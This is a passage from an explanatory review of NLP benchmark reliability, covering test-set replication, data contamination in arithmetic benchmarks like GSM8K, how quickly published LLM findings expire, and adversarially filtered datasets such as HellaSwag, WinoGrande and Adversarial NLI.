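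They built four new test sets, using nearly the same instructions, pay and processing code as the original. The first has 7,938 questions on 48 Wikipedia articles, which they took from the same list as SQuAD's articles, in the versions online around June 2016. The other three have about 10,000 questions each, on New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of household goods.

Miller and colleagues divide any drop in score into three parts. In terms of F1,

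F1(S) − F1(S′) = [F1(S) − F1(D)] + [F1(D) − F1(D′)] + [F1(D′) − F1(S′)].

S is the old test set and S′ the new one, while D and D′ are the unlimited supplies of questions they were drawn from. The first bracket measures adaptive overfitting, the second measures the effect of changing the kind of text, and the third is random variation from sampling the new questions, about 0.6 points either way. On new Wikipedia questions the second bracket should be close to zero, so a large drop would point to overfitting. On Reddit posts the first bracket is unchanged, so any further drop must come mainly from the change in text.

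| F1 | SQuAD | New Wikipedia | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 81.7 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 85.7 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 80.8 |
| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 85.9 | 83.8 | 69.2 |
| BiDAF (AllenNLP version) | 77.2 | 76.5 | 56.2 |
| People | 95.1 | 92.4 | 92.1 |

Scores on the old and new Wikipedia questions differed by an average of 1.5 points. The average drop was 3.8 points on the New York Times, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. BERT-Large lost 11.9 points on Amazon but only 1.9 on the new Wikipedia questions, so overfitting to the old test set can explain only a small part of its Amazon loss.

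The top models lost slightly more than the weak ones on the new Wikipedia questions, as adaptive overfitting would predict. But people also lost 2.7 points, as much as XLNet, and overfitting can't explain their drop, so the new questions are probably a little harder to answer perfectly. The human scores come from the graduate students and postdocs among the study's own researchers, who each practised on 500 training questions and together answered about 1,000 from each set. These participants lost almost nothing when the text changed from Wikipedia to the New York Times, and about three points on Reddit and Amazon.

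These results are evidence against one version of the Goodhart's law argument. Competition had not led models to overfit the SQuAD test set, and progress on it carried over to other kinds of text. Each point gained on SQuAD came with about 1.4 points on Amazon, so better models lost less when the text changed. The models' abilities were still narrower than people's, since they did much worse on informal writing that people found almost as easy as the SQuAD text.

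Miller and colleagues could not explain the drops on Reddit and Amazon. Questions on those texts needed knowledge of the world more than twice as often as SQuAD's did, but differences in the kind of reasoning required explained almost none of the drops. The type of answer and the grammar of the questions did not explain much either. Training on six datasets instead of one helped one model, Delphi, a good deal, but it hardly helped many others.

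XLNet's F1 fell by nearly 10 points on the New York Times test set, and its exact match score fell by 40 points. XLNet-123, a variant with almost the same SQuAD score, had no such drop. The much larger fall in exact match suggests that XLNet often found the right place in the text but marked the wrong span.

The study could not have detected every shortcut. Crowd workers wrote all the test sets under the same instructions, so the word-matching rule that Jia and Liang exposed could work on Amazon reviews too.

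In *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) tested eight large language models on a related change. They took passages from six question-answering datasets, found later versions that people had edited, and measured how closely each version matched the Wikipedia text in the model's training data. They concluded that drift away from the training text undermines the models' understanding. Their design tests whether a model depends on having read nearly the same passage before, a concern that did not apply to most of the SQuAD models.

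### New arithmetic problems to an old recipe

GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, is public along with its answers, so contamination is likely. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned 1,205 new problems for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* to find out how much contamination had raised scores. In one problem, a man buys six shares at $40 and wants to make a $24 profit, and the model has to give the selling price.

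The new set, GSM1k, can reveal contamination only if its problems are as hard as the old ones, so most of the work went into matching their difficulty.

1. Annotators saw three GSM8K problems that took a certain number of steps and wrote new ones with the same number. No language model took part.
2. Other annotators solved each problem without seeing the answer. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this stage, and 1,375 of those also passed a quality audit.
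3. The researchers discarded some of the rest so that the answers were about as large as GSM8K's, because models do worse with larger numbers.

People could hardly tell the new problems from the old ones. Annotators who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, while random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Other annotators solved an average of 4.36 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.07 old ones, so the new set may be slightly easier.

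The models with the largest drops scored 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Both sets have over 1,200 problems, so chance would rarely produce a gap of more than three points for a model that is right about 80% of the time. Nearly every version of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on GSM1k. Leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or no drop, and some Claude models did better on GSM1k.

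Zhang and colleagues also calculated the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test problems. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has trained on. Models that assigned the test problems a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.6 (r² = 0.36). This supports partial memorisation but leaves most of the variation unexplained. A developer could also raise a GSM8K score without any leak by training heavily on similar problems.

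Some of the clearest cases were little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard for open models. Many did substantially worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and Zhang and colleagues call this evidence of Goodhart's law. The SQuAD study found no such effect, so how much competition distorts scores seems to depend on the benchmark and what the competitors do.

A model with an inflated score may still have much of the ability the benchmark tests. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them, about as many as a model 25 times its size. The leading models showed little or no drop, either because their developers had kept the test problems out of the training data or because the models had learned enough arithmetic not to need them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap,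 and the company is unlikely to have removed the test problems for that model alone.

They kept GSM1k private so that it would not leak into training data too, but promised to publish it by June 2025. Once a test set like this is public, a new model may score high on it because it was trained on the questions.

### Changing the names, the numbers and the clauses

Writing 1,205 problems by hand is slow. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) instead turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and rules to keep the answers sensible. A program filled in each template 50 ways, producing 50 test sets of 100 problems each. The researchers tested 25 models on them, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI.

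For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the 100 original problems was in the upper half of the range of scores on the 50 new sets. Changing only the names had little effect, but changing the numbers lowered scores more. Contamination would produce this pattern, because a memorised answer stays correct when Sophie becomes Anna but not when 31 becomes 45. For Llama3-8B and GPT-4o, however, the drop was negligible.

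Mirzadeh and colleagues also consider the spread across the 50 sets a sign of fragile reasoning. For Gemma2-9B the best and worst sets differed by more than 12%, and for Phi-3.5-mini by around 15%. They say that nobody would expect such variation from a schoolchild who understood the mathematics, but this is an assumption, not a measurement. If a model is right on 80% of problems and its slips are random, its score on a set of 100 has a standard deviation of

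√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04,

or 4 points. Among 50 such sets, the best and the worst would typically differ by about 18 points. The figure is lower if some problems are reliably easy and others reliably hard, but the reported spreads are well within what occasional slips could produce. A pupil who sometimes makes arithmetic mistakes would show a spread as well.

The count of 21 out of 25 looks stronger, because a result at least this lopsided would occur only about once in 2,000 times if each model were equally likely to fall on either side. But every model answered the same 100 original problems, and if those are slightly easier than the average version from the templates, nearly all the models would do better on them, with or without contamination. Some templates also allow a wider range of numbers than the original problems, although Mirzadeh and colleagues checked that the models could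 still do the arithmetic. GSM1k is stronger evidence on this point, because Zhang and colleagues tested people on both sets and matched the size of the answers.

Next, Mirzadeh and colleagues made the problems longer. In one template, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute, falling to $0.50 after ten minutes, so an hour costs $31. Adding a third price of $0.30 after 25 minutes lowers the cost to $24, and a 25% discount on bills over $10 then lowers it to $18. Accuracy fell with each added clause, and the fall became steeper. This is weak evidence about understanding, because an extra clause can add more than one step. The discount, for example, requires both a comparison and a multiplication.

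GSM-NoOp, which adds irrelevant clauses to the questions, is a more revealing test. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, because the small kiwis still count, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted them and answered 185. Accuracy fell for all the models tested, by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini and substantially even for o1-preview.

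The researchers then showed the models eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant clause before asking them to solve a version that included it. This made no real difference for the main models. Llama3-8B also did no better after seeing eight solved examples of other problems in which the right solution ignored an irrelevant clause. A few models that were worse at ordinary GSM8K problems did much better after seeing solved versions of the same problem, and Mirzadeh and colleagues do not explain why.

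Some of the drop may come from assuming that every number in a problem matters. This is reasonable, since writers of school problems rarely include irrelevant numbers, and a pupil might make the same assumption about the small kiwis. Jia and Liang tested people on their distracting sentences, which helped show whether the items were confusing or the models were weak. Without a similar comparison, the size of the drop on GSM-NoOp is hard to interpret. Subtracting the small kiwis is still a mistake about meaning, since nothing in the problem suggests that Oliver threw any away.

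Both arithmetic studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, and results for newer models are mixed. In early 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini-high still did badly when researchers subtly changed the conditions of school problems, but the small and mid-sized models in the 2026 rewording studies solved most GSM8K problems in most wordings. Neither result comes from rerunning GSM-NoOp directly.

### How contamination differs from a shortcut

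Contamination and shortcuts both inflate benchmark scores, but researchers need different tests to find them. Memorising GSM8K's answers doesn't help a model on GSM1k, but a model that automatically uses every number in a problem in its calculation would do equally well on both sets if they include only numbers that matter.

| Test | Model that memorised answers | Model that uses every number |
|---|---|---|
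| GSM8K | Memory helps | Rule works |
| GSM1k | Memory does not help | Rule works |
| GSM-NoOp | Memory does not help | Rule fails |

New names and numbers hardly affected Llama3-8B's score, for example, so memorised answers probably contributed little to it, yet the model still subtracted the small kiwis. Removing every GSM8K problem from its training data would not have fixed that mistake.

The SQuAD study contains an unusually clear case of contamination. Developers could see the answers in SQuAD's development set but not in its test set. Almost all the models scored similarly on both sets, even though developers had used the development set heavily to choose between designs. The exceptions were three models that developers had trained directly on the development set.

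Outsiders seldom know what data a model was trained on, so they infer contamination from gaps like these. A gap could also appear because the new problems are harder, and the lack of a gap could mean that the model was trained on very similar ones. Zhang and colleagues note that a program that changes only the numbers in a problem covers a tiny part of the possible problems, so a model could learn the template and fail on anything else.

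### Whether rankings hold up better than scores

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, argues that rankings of models can replicate even when their scores do not. Someone choosing between two models may not mind if both scores are ten points too high, provided the better model still ranks first. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) quotes Hardt calling benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and describes his interest in why they have driven progress despite their faults. Stable rankings would partly explain this progress, because researchers mostly use benchmarks to decide which of two designs to keep.

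The SQuAD results fit his argument well. The models scored far lower on Amazon reviews than on Wikipedia, but a linear fit to their SQuAD scores predicted their Amazon scores closely (R² = 0.89). BERT-Large ranked eighth on both. XLNet fell from first to fifth, while most of the other models that Miller and colleagues list moved by two places or fewer. On the new Wikipedia questions, Jenga, a mid-ranked model, fell nine places although its score dropped only 2.7 points, so rank means little where many models have similar scores.

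Contamination can change a ranking because it does not affect all models equally. For example, if a model that scores 80% on GSM8K loses 8 points on new problems and one that scores 76% loses none, the second model leads by 4 points on the new problems. A ranking on one test also holds on another only if the same things raise scores on both. The hundred copies of BERT were nearly equal on MultiNLI but far apart on HANS, so their MultiNLI scores could not have predicted their order on HANS.

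Even a stable ranking does not show whether the models understand language. If all of them use a shortcut and some use it better, they will keep the same order on every new test set where the shortcut works. A hospital or bank also cannot judge from a ranking whether the best model is good enough to use.

### Citing the failures of old models

People can understate a model's ability as well as overstate it when they interpret benchmark results. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), Bowman objected that researchers, often in reaction to hype, cited the failures of obsolete systems as if they described current ones. He thought this damaged the credibility of NLP researchers and left people less prepared for what the technology might do.

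All sixteen models that Jia and Liang tested on Adversarial SQuAD date from before BERT. Citing those models' poor scores as proof that "language models" cannot ignore a distracting sentence applies the result to systems that Jia and Liang never tested. On Miller and colleagues' Amazon questions, which nobody had trained for, scores rose by nearly 30 points in about three years, from 56.2 for a 2016 version of BiDAF to 85.7 for XLNet-123, a variant of a 2019 model.

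Slow publication makes the problem worse. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) describes an April 2026 study that concluded that doctoral students outperform generative AI on certain biology questions. The researchers had tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Turner praises the study's design and notes that the researchers acknowledge this limitation, but he would not draw general conclusions from the study. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) describes the same problem in other published studies.

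*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) argues that an old result is still evidence about the system researchers tested, and that it makes no sense to discount results by a fixed amount for their age. Readers should instead ask which part of a conclusion depends on the model being current. Claims about accuracy, rankings, or what "AI cannot do" usually depend heavily on this, while findings about how people work with a system may hold for longer.

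BERT still failed most of the non-entailed HANS items in *UNMASK* (2026) because the model and training data were the same as in 2019. This result provides little evidence about prompted models.

Reiter (2026) argues in *comparing performance of llms is not very interesting* that tables comparing models are usually obsolete by the time anyone reads them. He suggests that results age better when they focus on failures shared by every tested model, since these may be general. For this reason, the near-universal drops on GSM-NoOp are more interesting than any single model's score. Shared failures can still disappear, since developers train their models in similar ways and tend to change their methods at about the same time.

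### Fifty old claims and twenty newer models

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, measured how quickly such findings go out of date. They took 50 widely cited claims about large language models and repeated each test on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026 by eight developers. For each claim, they fitted a trend to how the size of the effect changed with model release date. They divided the trend's value at the end of September 2026 by the effect in the original paper. A result of 1 means the effect is as strong as in the original paper, and 0 means it has disappeared.

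| Verdict | Claims | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% | Miscounting letters; inventing citations; missing facts in the middle of a long text |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% | Trouble with two-step questions; social biases; judges' preference for longer answers |
| Persists | 8 | 16% | Mostly claims about preferences and judgment |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% | Judges favouring their own output; praise that follows the user's preference; uneven "random" numbers |

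A claim has "expired" when the effect it reports has fallen to a fifth of its original size or less. A 2023 study found that 55% of the citations ChatGPT gave were fake. If the effect is the share of fake citations, the claim expires when the trend reaches 11%, which is still one citation in nine. The newest models were well below that and rarely invented a citation. But a claim can expire while some individual models still show a strong effect.

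A few of the claims concern changes to a prompt that should not affect the answer. Three of these no longer hold: that models decline to answer more often in Arabic than in English, that they give up correct answers when the user challenges them, and that they have more trouble with a fact when it is moved to the middle of a long text. The "reversal curse", in which a model learns from its training data that A is B but cannot answer a question that starts from B, has weakened but not disappeared. None of these tests simply rewords a question, so the findings do not contradict the 2026 results, in which models answered some questions correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another.

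Five of the nine claims about reasoning and six of the eleven about sycophancy and deception no longer hold. Failures of ability have faded faster than habits of judgment. This is roughly what one would expect if developers train mainly for correct answers, since such training would not specifically correct a model's preference for its own writing.

With 50 claims, the 44% share has a sampling error of about 14 points either way, and widely cited claims are not a random sample of all findings. According to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, a second-hand report of coverage in Nature, the claims come from papers published between late 2022 and late 2025, and the analysis has not been peer reviewed. The most recent claims had less than a year in which to expire, so more of them may still do so. Queen and Zou's trends describe new releases, but many people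 still use older models.

### Why an old failure disappears

Developers can use published failures to decide what to fix. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, told Axios that AI companies spend their time on "producing models that respond to observed problems". This work is useful, but it makes each well-known failure test a target. A newer model that passes may have gained the missing ability, learned a narrow fix for that kind of item, or trained on the test items themselves. Even a narrow fix can produce a perfect score, as when BERT scored 100% on HANS after extra training on the same templates.

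To tell these explanations apart, researchers can write new items for failure tests, as Zhang and colleagues did for GSM8K. The new items should test the same weakness in a different form. To check whether a model can now count letters, for example, researchers could use invented words instead of "strawberry", the word that made the failure famous. A model that has learned to count should count the letters equally well in both. For HANS, the new items would need sentence structures that the published templates don't contain, along with ordinary sentences to detect a model that has simply started to answer "non-entailment" more often.

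Old tests can also count a newer model's correct answer as wrong. *When Benchmarks Age*, by Jiang, Chang and Xu, gives the example of a question about which country has the most people. The benchmark's answer is China, while modern models correctly answer India. Researchers who rerun an old test therefore have to check that its answers are still correct.

A model's benchmark scores also don't necessarily carry over to the version that replaces it. *The Moving Target* ran five trustworthiness benchmarks on three successive generations of the Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma models, with three versions of the prompt for each. Scores changed between generations by more than chance would explain. To attribute such a change to the model, researchers need to test the old and new versions in the same way, and often they no longer can. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) found that ten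 of the fifteen models named in its own study were no longer available to query on 17 August 2026.

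## Datasets built to be hard for existing models

A test that one generation of models fails may be easy for the next, so researchers then have to write another. Starting in 2018, several groups tried to shorten this cycle by using existing models to help build the test. An adversarial dataset consists of items written or selected because an existing model, often called the adversary, got them wrong. If the adversary relies on a shortcut, the shortcut should fail on many of these items.

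Researchers have built such datasets in two ways. In adversarial filtering, a program removes or replaces items that are easy for an existing model, called the adversary. In human-and-model collection, people try to write items that the adversary gets wrong.

### Adversarial filtering in SWAG

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) built *SWAG* from pairs of consecutive video captions, cutting off the end of the second caption in each pair. A model has to choose the right ending from four. One item begins "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She", and the right ending is "nervously sets her fingers on the keys". In one of the wrong endings, she sits on a bench while her sister plays with a doll.

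Crowd workers' writing habits had revealed the labels in SNLI, so the researchers used a language model instead of people to write the wrong endings. The model generated 1,023 endings for each item, and a filter selected from them.

1. Assign nine of the machine-written endings to each item.
2. Split the items at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
3. Train a classifier on the first part to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
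4. In the second part, find the wrong endings that the classifier rates below the real one. Replace two of them per item with endings that it finds more convincing.
5. Repeat with a new random split until the classifier stops getting worse.

The classifier combined four simple models that used stylistic features, such as an ending's length and word choice. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance. Crowd workers then compared the real ending with five of the endings left after filtering. The researchers kept the real ending as the correct answer if the workers ranked it first or second, which happened 73.7% of the time.

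The finished dataset has 113,000 questions. People scored 88% and the best models under 60%. BERT came out later the same year and scored 86.7%.

### HellaSwag

In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found that BERT had done so well mostly by learning to recognise the style of machine-written text. When they removed the first caption and the start of the second, leaving only the four endings, BERT's accuracy fell by just 12 points, to 74.8%. Shuffling the words within each ending instead lowered accuracy by less than 10 points. With only shuffled endings, BERT still scored 60.4%, slightly more than the best earlier model had scored on the intact questions.

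The filter had missed this style partly because the language model that wrote the endings was too weak. When the researchers used BERT itself to filter that model's endings, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%. When they did the same with endings written by GPT, a stronger model from OpenAI, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%.

For HellaSwag, GPT therefore wrote the wrong endings and BERT-Large, the bigger version of BERT, filtered them. The researchers used video captions again and added passages from WikiHow, a website of instructions for everyday tasks. Filtering alone made some questions unfair because some of the machine-written endings were perfectly realistic. People initially chose the right ending for only 60% of the captions. After workers marked such endings for replacement over several rounds, people scored 94% on the captions.

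On HellaSwag's final 70,000 questions, BERT-Large scored 47.3%, GPT 41.7% and people 95.6%. A BERT-Large model trained on SWAG scored 34.6% on HellaSwag, where guessing gives 25%. The two datasets share a task and a source of videos, so most of what BERT had learned from SWAG was specific to that dataset.

Zellers and colleagues also estimated, by extrapolating from the models of 2019, that matching human accuracy on HellaSwag would take more than 100,000 years of computing on a single graphics processor unless algorithms improved. They expected that somebody would eventually solve the dataset, and proposed building a new one in the same format, using the newest models to generate and filter the wrong answers.

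### AFLite and WinoGrande

SWAG's method needs a large supply of wrong answers. AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering) instead removes items from a dataset that people have already written. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced it for a collection modelled on Winograd schemas, such as the pair about the trophy and the suitcase. Crowd workers wrote 77,000 questions in pairs, and 53,000 passed a check by three other workers before filtering.

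1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions and discard those questions.
2. Use this RoBERTa model to turn each of the other 47,000 into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.
3. Train a simple linear classifier on the embeddings of 10,000 random questions and let it predict the answers to the rest. Do this 64 times with different samples.
4. Give each question a score: the number of correct predictions divided by the number of predictions made for it.
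5. Remove up to 500 questions with the highest scores, provided they score at least 0.75. Return to step 3 until fewer than 500 qualify.

In the first pass, a typical question is outside the training sample in about 50 of the 64 trials (64 × 37,000/47,000). If the classifiers answer it correctly in 45 of these, its score is 0.90 and the filter may remove it. Guessing between two options would give a score of about 0.5.

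AFLite, which removes questions whose answers a simple classifier can predict from RoBERTa's embeddings, left 12,282 questions, about a quarter of those it started with. One removed question asks what "them" refers to in a sentence about a monkey who loved to play with the balls but ignored the blocks because he found them exciting. Sakaguchi and colleagues consider this too easy because "loved" and "exciting" are both positive, so a model can match the two words. But a person would also reason that the monkey enjoys what he finds exciting. AFLite removes predictable questions whether or not the prediction relies on an artifact.

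The filter also split up many pairs by removing one question and keeping the other. Without its partner, a question can no longer show whether a model ignores the changed word. Sakaguchi and colleagues write that about a third of the remaining questions have no partner, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) gives the share as slightly more than half.

RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the filtered test set, and people scored 94.0%. RoBERTa had trained on 40,938 questions, of which the filter had removed all but 9,248. When it trained on only those 9,248, it did no better than guessing, but it scored 74.7% after training on 10,234 questions chosen at random from the larger set. RoBERTa must therefore have learned something from the removed questions that also worked on the filtered test. That could be useful knowledge or a shortcut that the filter had failed to eliminate.

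### Filtering SNLI

In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020), Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues used AFLite to make three filtered versions of SNLI. They used embeddings from a different model to filter each version, then trained and tested several models on each.

| Accuracy (%) | Original SNLI | Filtered with ESIM | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 88.7 | 61.5 | 54.2 | 51.9 |
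| BERT | 91.3 | 74.7 | 61.8 | 57.0 |
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 78.9 | 71.4 | 62.6 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 53.6 | 49.5 | 48.5 |
| People | 88.1 | 82.3 | 80.3 | 77.8 |

The strictest filter reduced the training set from 550,000 pairs to 92,000, but the smaller training set explains little of the drop in accuracy. RoBERTa still scored 88.3% on the original items after training on 92,000 randomly chosen pairs.

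Le Bras and colleagues conclude that the usual scores overestimate what models can do. This is probably right, but 62.6% is not RoBERTa's true accuracy at natural language inference either. Human accuracy also fell by 10 points on the filtered data, and they acknowledge that the filter may remove items that are easy for good reasons. The filter also tends to keep items with wrong labels, since a classifier that has learned the task properly will get those wrong. People disagreed with the gold label on 11.9% of items in the original SNLI and 22.2% in the version filtered with RoBERTa.

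Results on HANS are better evidence that the filter removed shortcuts. Le Bras and colleagues used a milder filter, which kept 182,000 pairs, and tested RoBERTa on the HANS items where the hypothesis does not follow from the premise.

| RoBERTa's training data | Lexical overlap (%) | Subsequence (%) | Constituent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI (550,000 pairs) | 88.4 | 28.2 | 21.7 |
| 182,000 random pairs | 56.6 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
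| 182,000 filtered pairs | 94.1 | 46.3 | 38.5 |

The model trained on filtered pairs, a third of the full data, relied less on all three rules than the model trained on everything. But it still followed the subsequence and constituent rules more often than not, and the two models did about equally well on most other tests.

### People against a model: Adversarial NLI

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) asked crowd workers to write new items that would fool a strong model, whereas filtering can only select from existing items.

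1. A worker reads a short passage and receives a label, such as "contradiction".
2. The worker writes a hypothesis that fits the label and sees at once how probable the model considers each of the three labels.
3. If the model is right, the worker tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones. If the model is wrong, the worker explains why it might have failed.
4. Two other people judge each item that fooled the model, and a third decides if they disagree. The researchers discard the item if the checkers still do not agree with the writer, though the checkers can also overrule the writer's label.
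5. At the end of the round, the researchers set aside a test set made up only of confirmed errors. They train a stronger model on the remaining items and start a new round against it.

In one item, the passage defines a melee weapon as one for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast to ranged weapons. A worker wrote that melee weapons are good for both ranged and hand-to-hand combat. The model answered "entailment", but the sentence contradicts the passage.

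The adversary in the first round was BERT, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. In the second and third rounds it was a group of RoBERTa models, also trained on the items from earlier rounds. The program picked one model from the group at random for each attempt, so that workers would not just exploit the quirks of a single model. The third round added passages from news, fiction, speeches and how-to articles to those from Wikipedia.

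| Round | Adversary | Confirmed errors (%) | Average tries | RoBERTa after all rounds (%) | Same, hypothesis only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 18.3 | 3.4 | 73.8 | 49.7 |
| 2 | RoBERTa group | 8.1 | 6.4 | 48.9 | 46.3 |
| 3 | Stronger RoBERTa group | 8.6 | 6.4 | 44.4 | 42.8 |

The third column gives the share of collected items for which the checkers confirmed that the model was wrong. This share fell by more than half after the first round, and workers needed nearly twice as many tries, so the later models were harder to fool. On Wikipedia passages alone, the share fell further in the third round, to 6.9%.

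The last two columns show the test accuracy of a RoBERTa model trained on all three rounds and on older data. In the second and third rounds, reading the passage improved its accuracy by only about two points. Nie and colleagues attribute this small gain to the difficulty of the test items. To rule out poor training data as the cause, they trained RoBERTa on Adversarial NLI alone and found that it scored about 86% on MultiNLI, matching BERT trained on MultiNLI itself. But difficulty does not explain why a model that is not given the passage gets 46.3% on the second round, when guessing gives 33.3%. The workers' habits evidently left patterns in these hypotheses too, even though the workers were trying to fool a model that had learned such patterns from SNLI and MultiNLI.

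### Dynabench

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned this procedure into a public website. Researchers at Facebook AI Research and several universities took part. The site began with four tasks: NLI, question answering, sentiment and hate speech. Anyone could try to fool a current model, and other people checked the successful attempts. In 2022 *Dynatask* introduced software for creating new tasks on the site.

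The confirmed error rates ranged from 33% for NLI to 44% for hate speech, which Kiela and colleagues take as a clear sign that NLP is far from solved. People were trying to cause these errors, so the rates don't measure how often a model fails on ordinary text.

The developers changed the procedure from task to task. For sentiment, workers wrote more varied sentences when they edited a real review than when they wrote from scratch. For hate speech, trained analysts wrote the items over four rounds. In the last three, they also wrote a second version of about half of their entries, changed just enough to reverse the label, much as experts do for contrast sets. The model from the final round scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests.

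Collecting adversarial examples costs more than ordinary data collection. An item in Adversarial NLI cost close to $1.00 to write and check, compared with about $0.50 for a checked item in SNLI and $0.64 in MultiNLI. Kiela and colleagues argue that the higher price could be good value if adversarial benchmarks last longer.

### How long the datasets stayed hard

| Dataset | Adversary | People (%) | Best model at launch (%) | Later result |
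|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG (August 2018) | Four style classifiers | 88 | Under 60 | 86.7% (BERT, 2018) |
| HellaSwag (May 2019) | BERT-Large | 95.6 | 47.3 | 87% from the endings alone (Qwen3-4B, 2025) |
| WinoGrande (July 2019) | RoBERTa | 94.0 | 79.1 | 91.2% (UNICORN, by January 2022) |
| Adversarial NLI, round 3 (October 2019) | RoBERTa group | – | 48.3 | Barely above guessing on the whole dataset (GPT-3, 2020) |

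SWAG stayed hard for only a few months, because BERT was much stronger than the classifiers used to filter the dataset. HellaSwag's filter was far better, but later models could still exploit its endings. Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, that did even better on HellaSwag without the context than BERT had done on SWAG. A filter removes the patterns that its own model can detect, but a later model may find others.

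UNICORN's 91.2% on WinoGrande is within three points of the human score. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* calls this a high score "despite little progress in commonsense reasoning". Models that were prompted, rather than trained on WinoGrande's large training set, scored somewhat lower. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists 87.5% for GPT-4, 83.7% for Google's open model Gemma 2 27B, and 80.2% for the largest version of LLaMA 2. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are at best a lower limit for the leading models of 2026.

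XLNet, trained on all the rounds, had the best score on the third round of Adversarial NLI in 2019. GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, was given only a few examples. Neither result is evidence that the dataset would be hard for the models of 2026.

### Training on adversarial items

Nie and colleagues hoped that training on their items would also improve models. Replacing part of the SNLI and MultiNLI training data with the same amount of adversarial data raised RoBERTa's accuracy on the first round's development set from 45.1% to 72.6% and hardly changed its accuracy on SNLI and MultiNLI. But most of the gain was on items made by the same procedure as the adversarial training data, so RoBERTa may have learned what such items look like.

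Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned crowd workers to write questions with or without a model to fool, so differences between the workers could not explain the results. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial datasets, but they did worse on a varied collection of datasets from other sources.

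The strongest evidence against training only on adversarial data as a general remedy for shortcuts comes from an earlier study of question answering, which Kiela and colleagues cite. Models trained this way did worse on ordinary questions, while models trained on both adversarial and ordinary data did as well on them as before or slightly better.

One round of collection may also be too few. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) describes an experiment that ran twenty small rounds of NLI writing on the same passages to imitate years of collection. Workers faced no model, a fixed model, or a model that changed over the rounds. This design can separate the benefit of facing any model from the benefit of facing one that improves. However, the test hypotheses concern the same passages as the training items, so the argument that the method would work for language in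 general depends on the results holding with many more passages.

### What another model's failures measure

Suppose two models each answer 90% of ordinary items correctly, and someone builds a test using only items the first model gets wrong. The first model scores 0%. The second scores 90% if its errors are unrelated to the first model's, but 50% if it also gets half of those items wrong. A model's score on such a test therefore depends both on how good it is and on how closely it resembles the model used to choose the items.

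In his talk on benchmarks, Bowman objects that using a specific target model can "artificially penalize" models that work in the same way. The Adversarial NLI scores fit this objection. After training on all the data, RoBERTa beat XLNet by six points on the first round, where BERT was the adversary. XLNet led by two points on the second round and four on the third, where RoBERTa was the adversary. These leads are small for test sets of 1,000 and 1,200 items and could be partly due to chance.

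In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used AFLite to filter test data with 18 different adversary models. Stronger adversaries lowered the tested models' scores more. In smaller experiments on Adversarial NLI and AdversarialQA, a similar dataset of questions, the adversary's score fell more than other models' scores.

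The penalty does not always reverse the ranking. BERT-Large had the highest score on HellaSwag even though the dataset was filtered using it. RoBERTa stayed ahead of BERT on every filtered version of SNLI, but its lead was 4.2 points after filtering with ESIM embeddings, 5.6 with RoBERTa embeddings and 9.6 with BERT embeddings. The choice of filtering model therefore more than doubled the apparent difference between the same two models.

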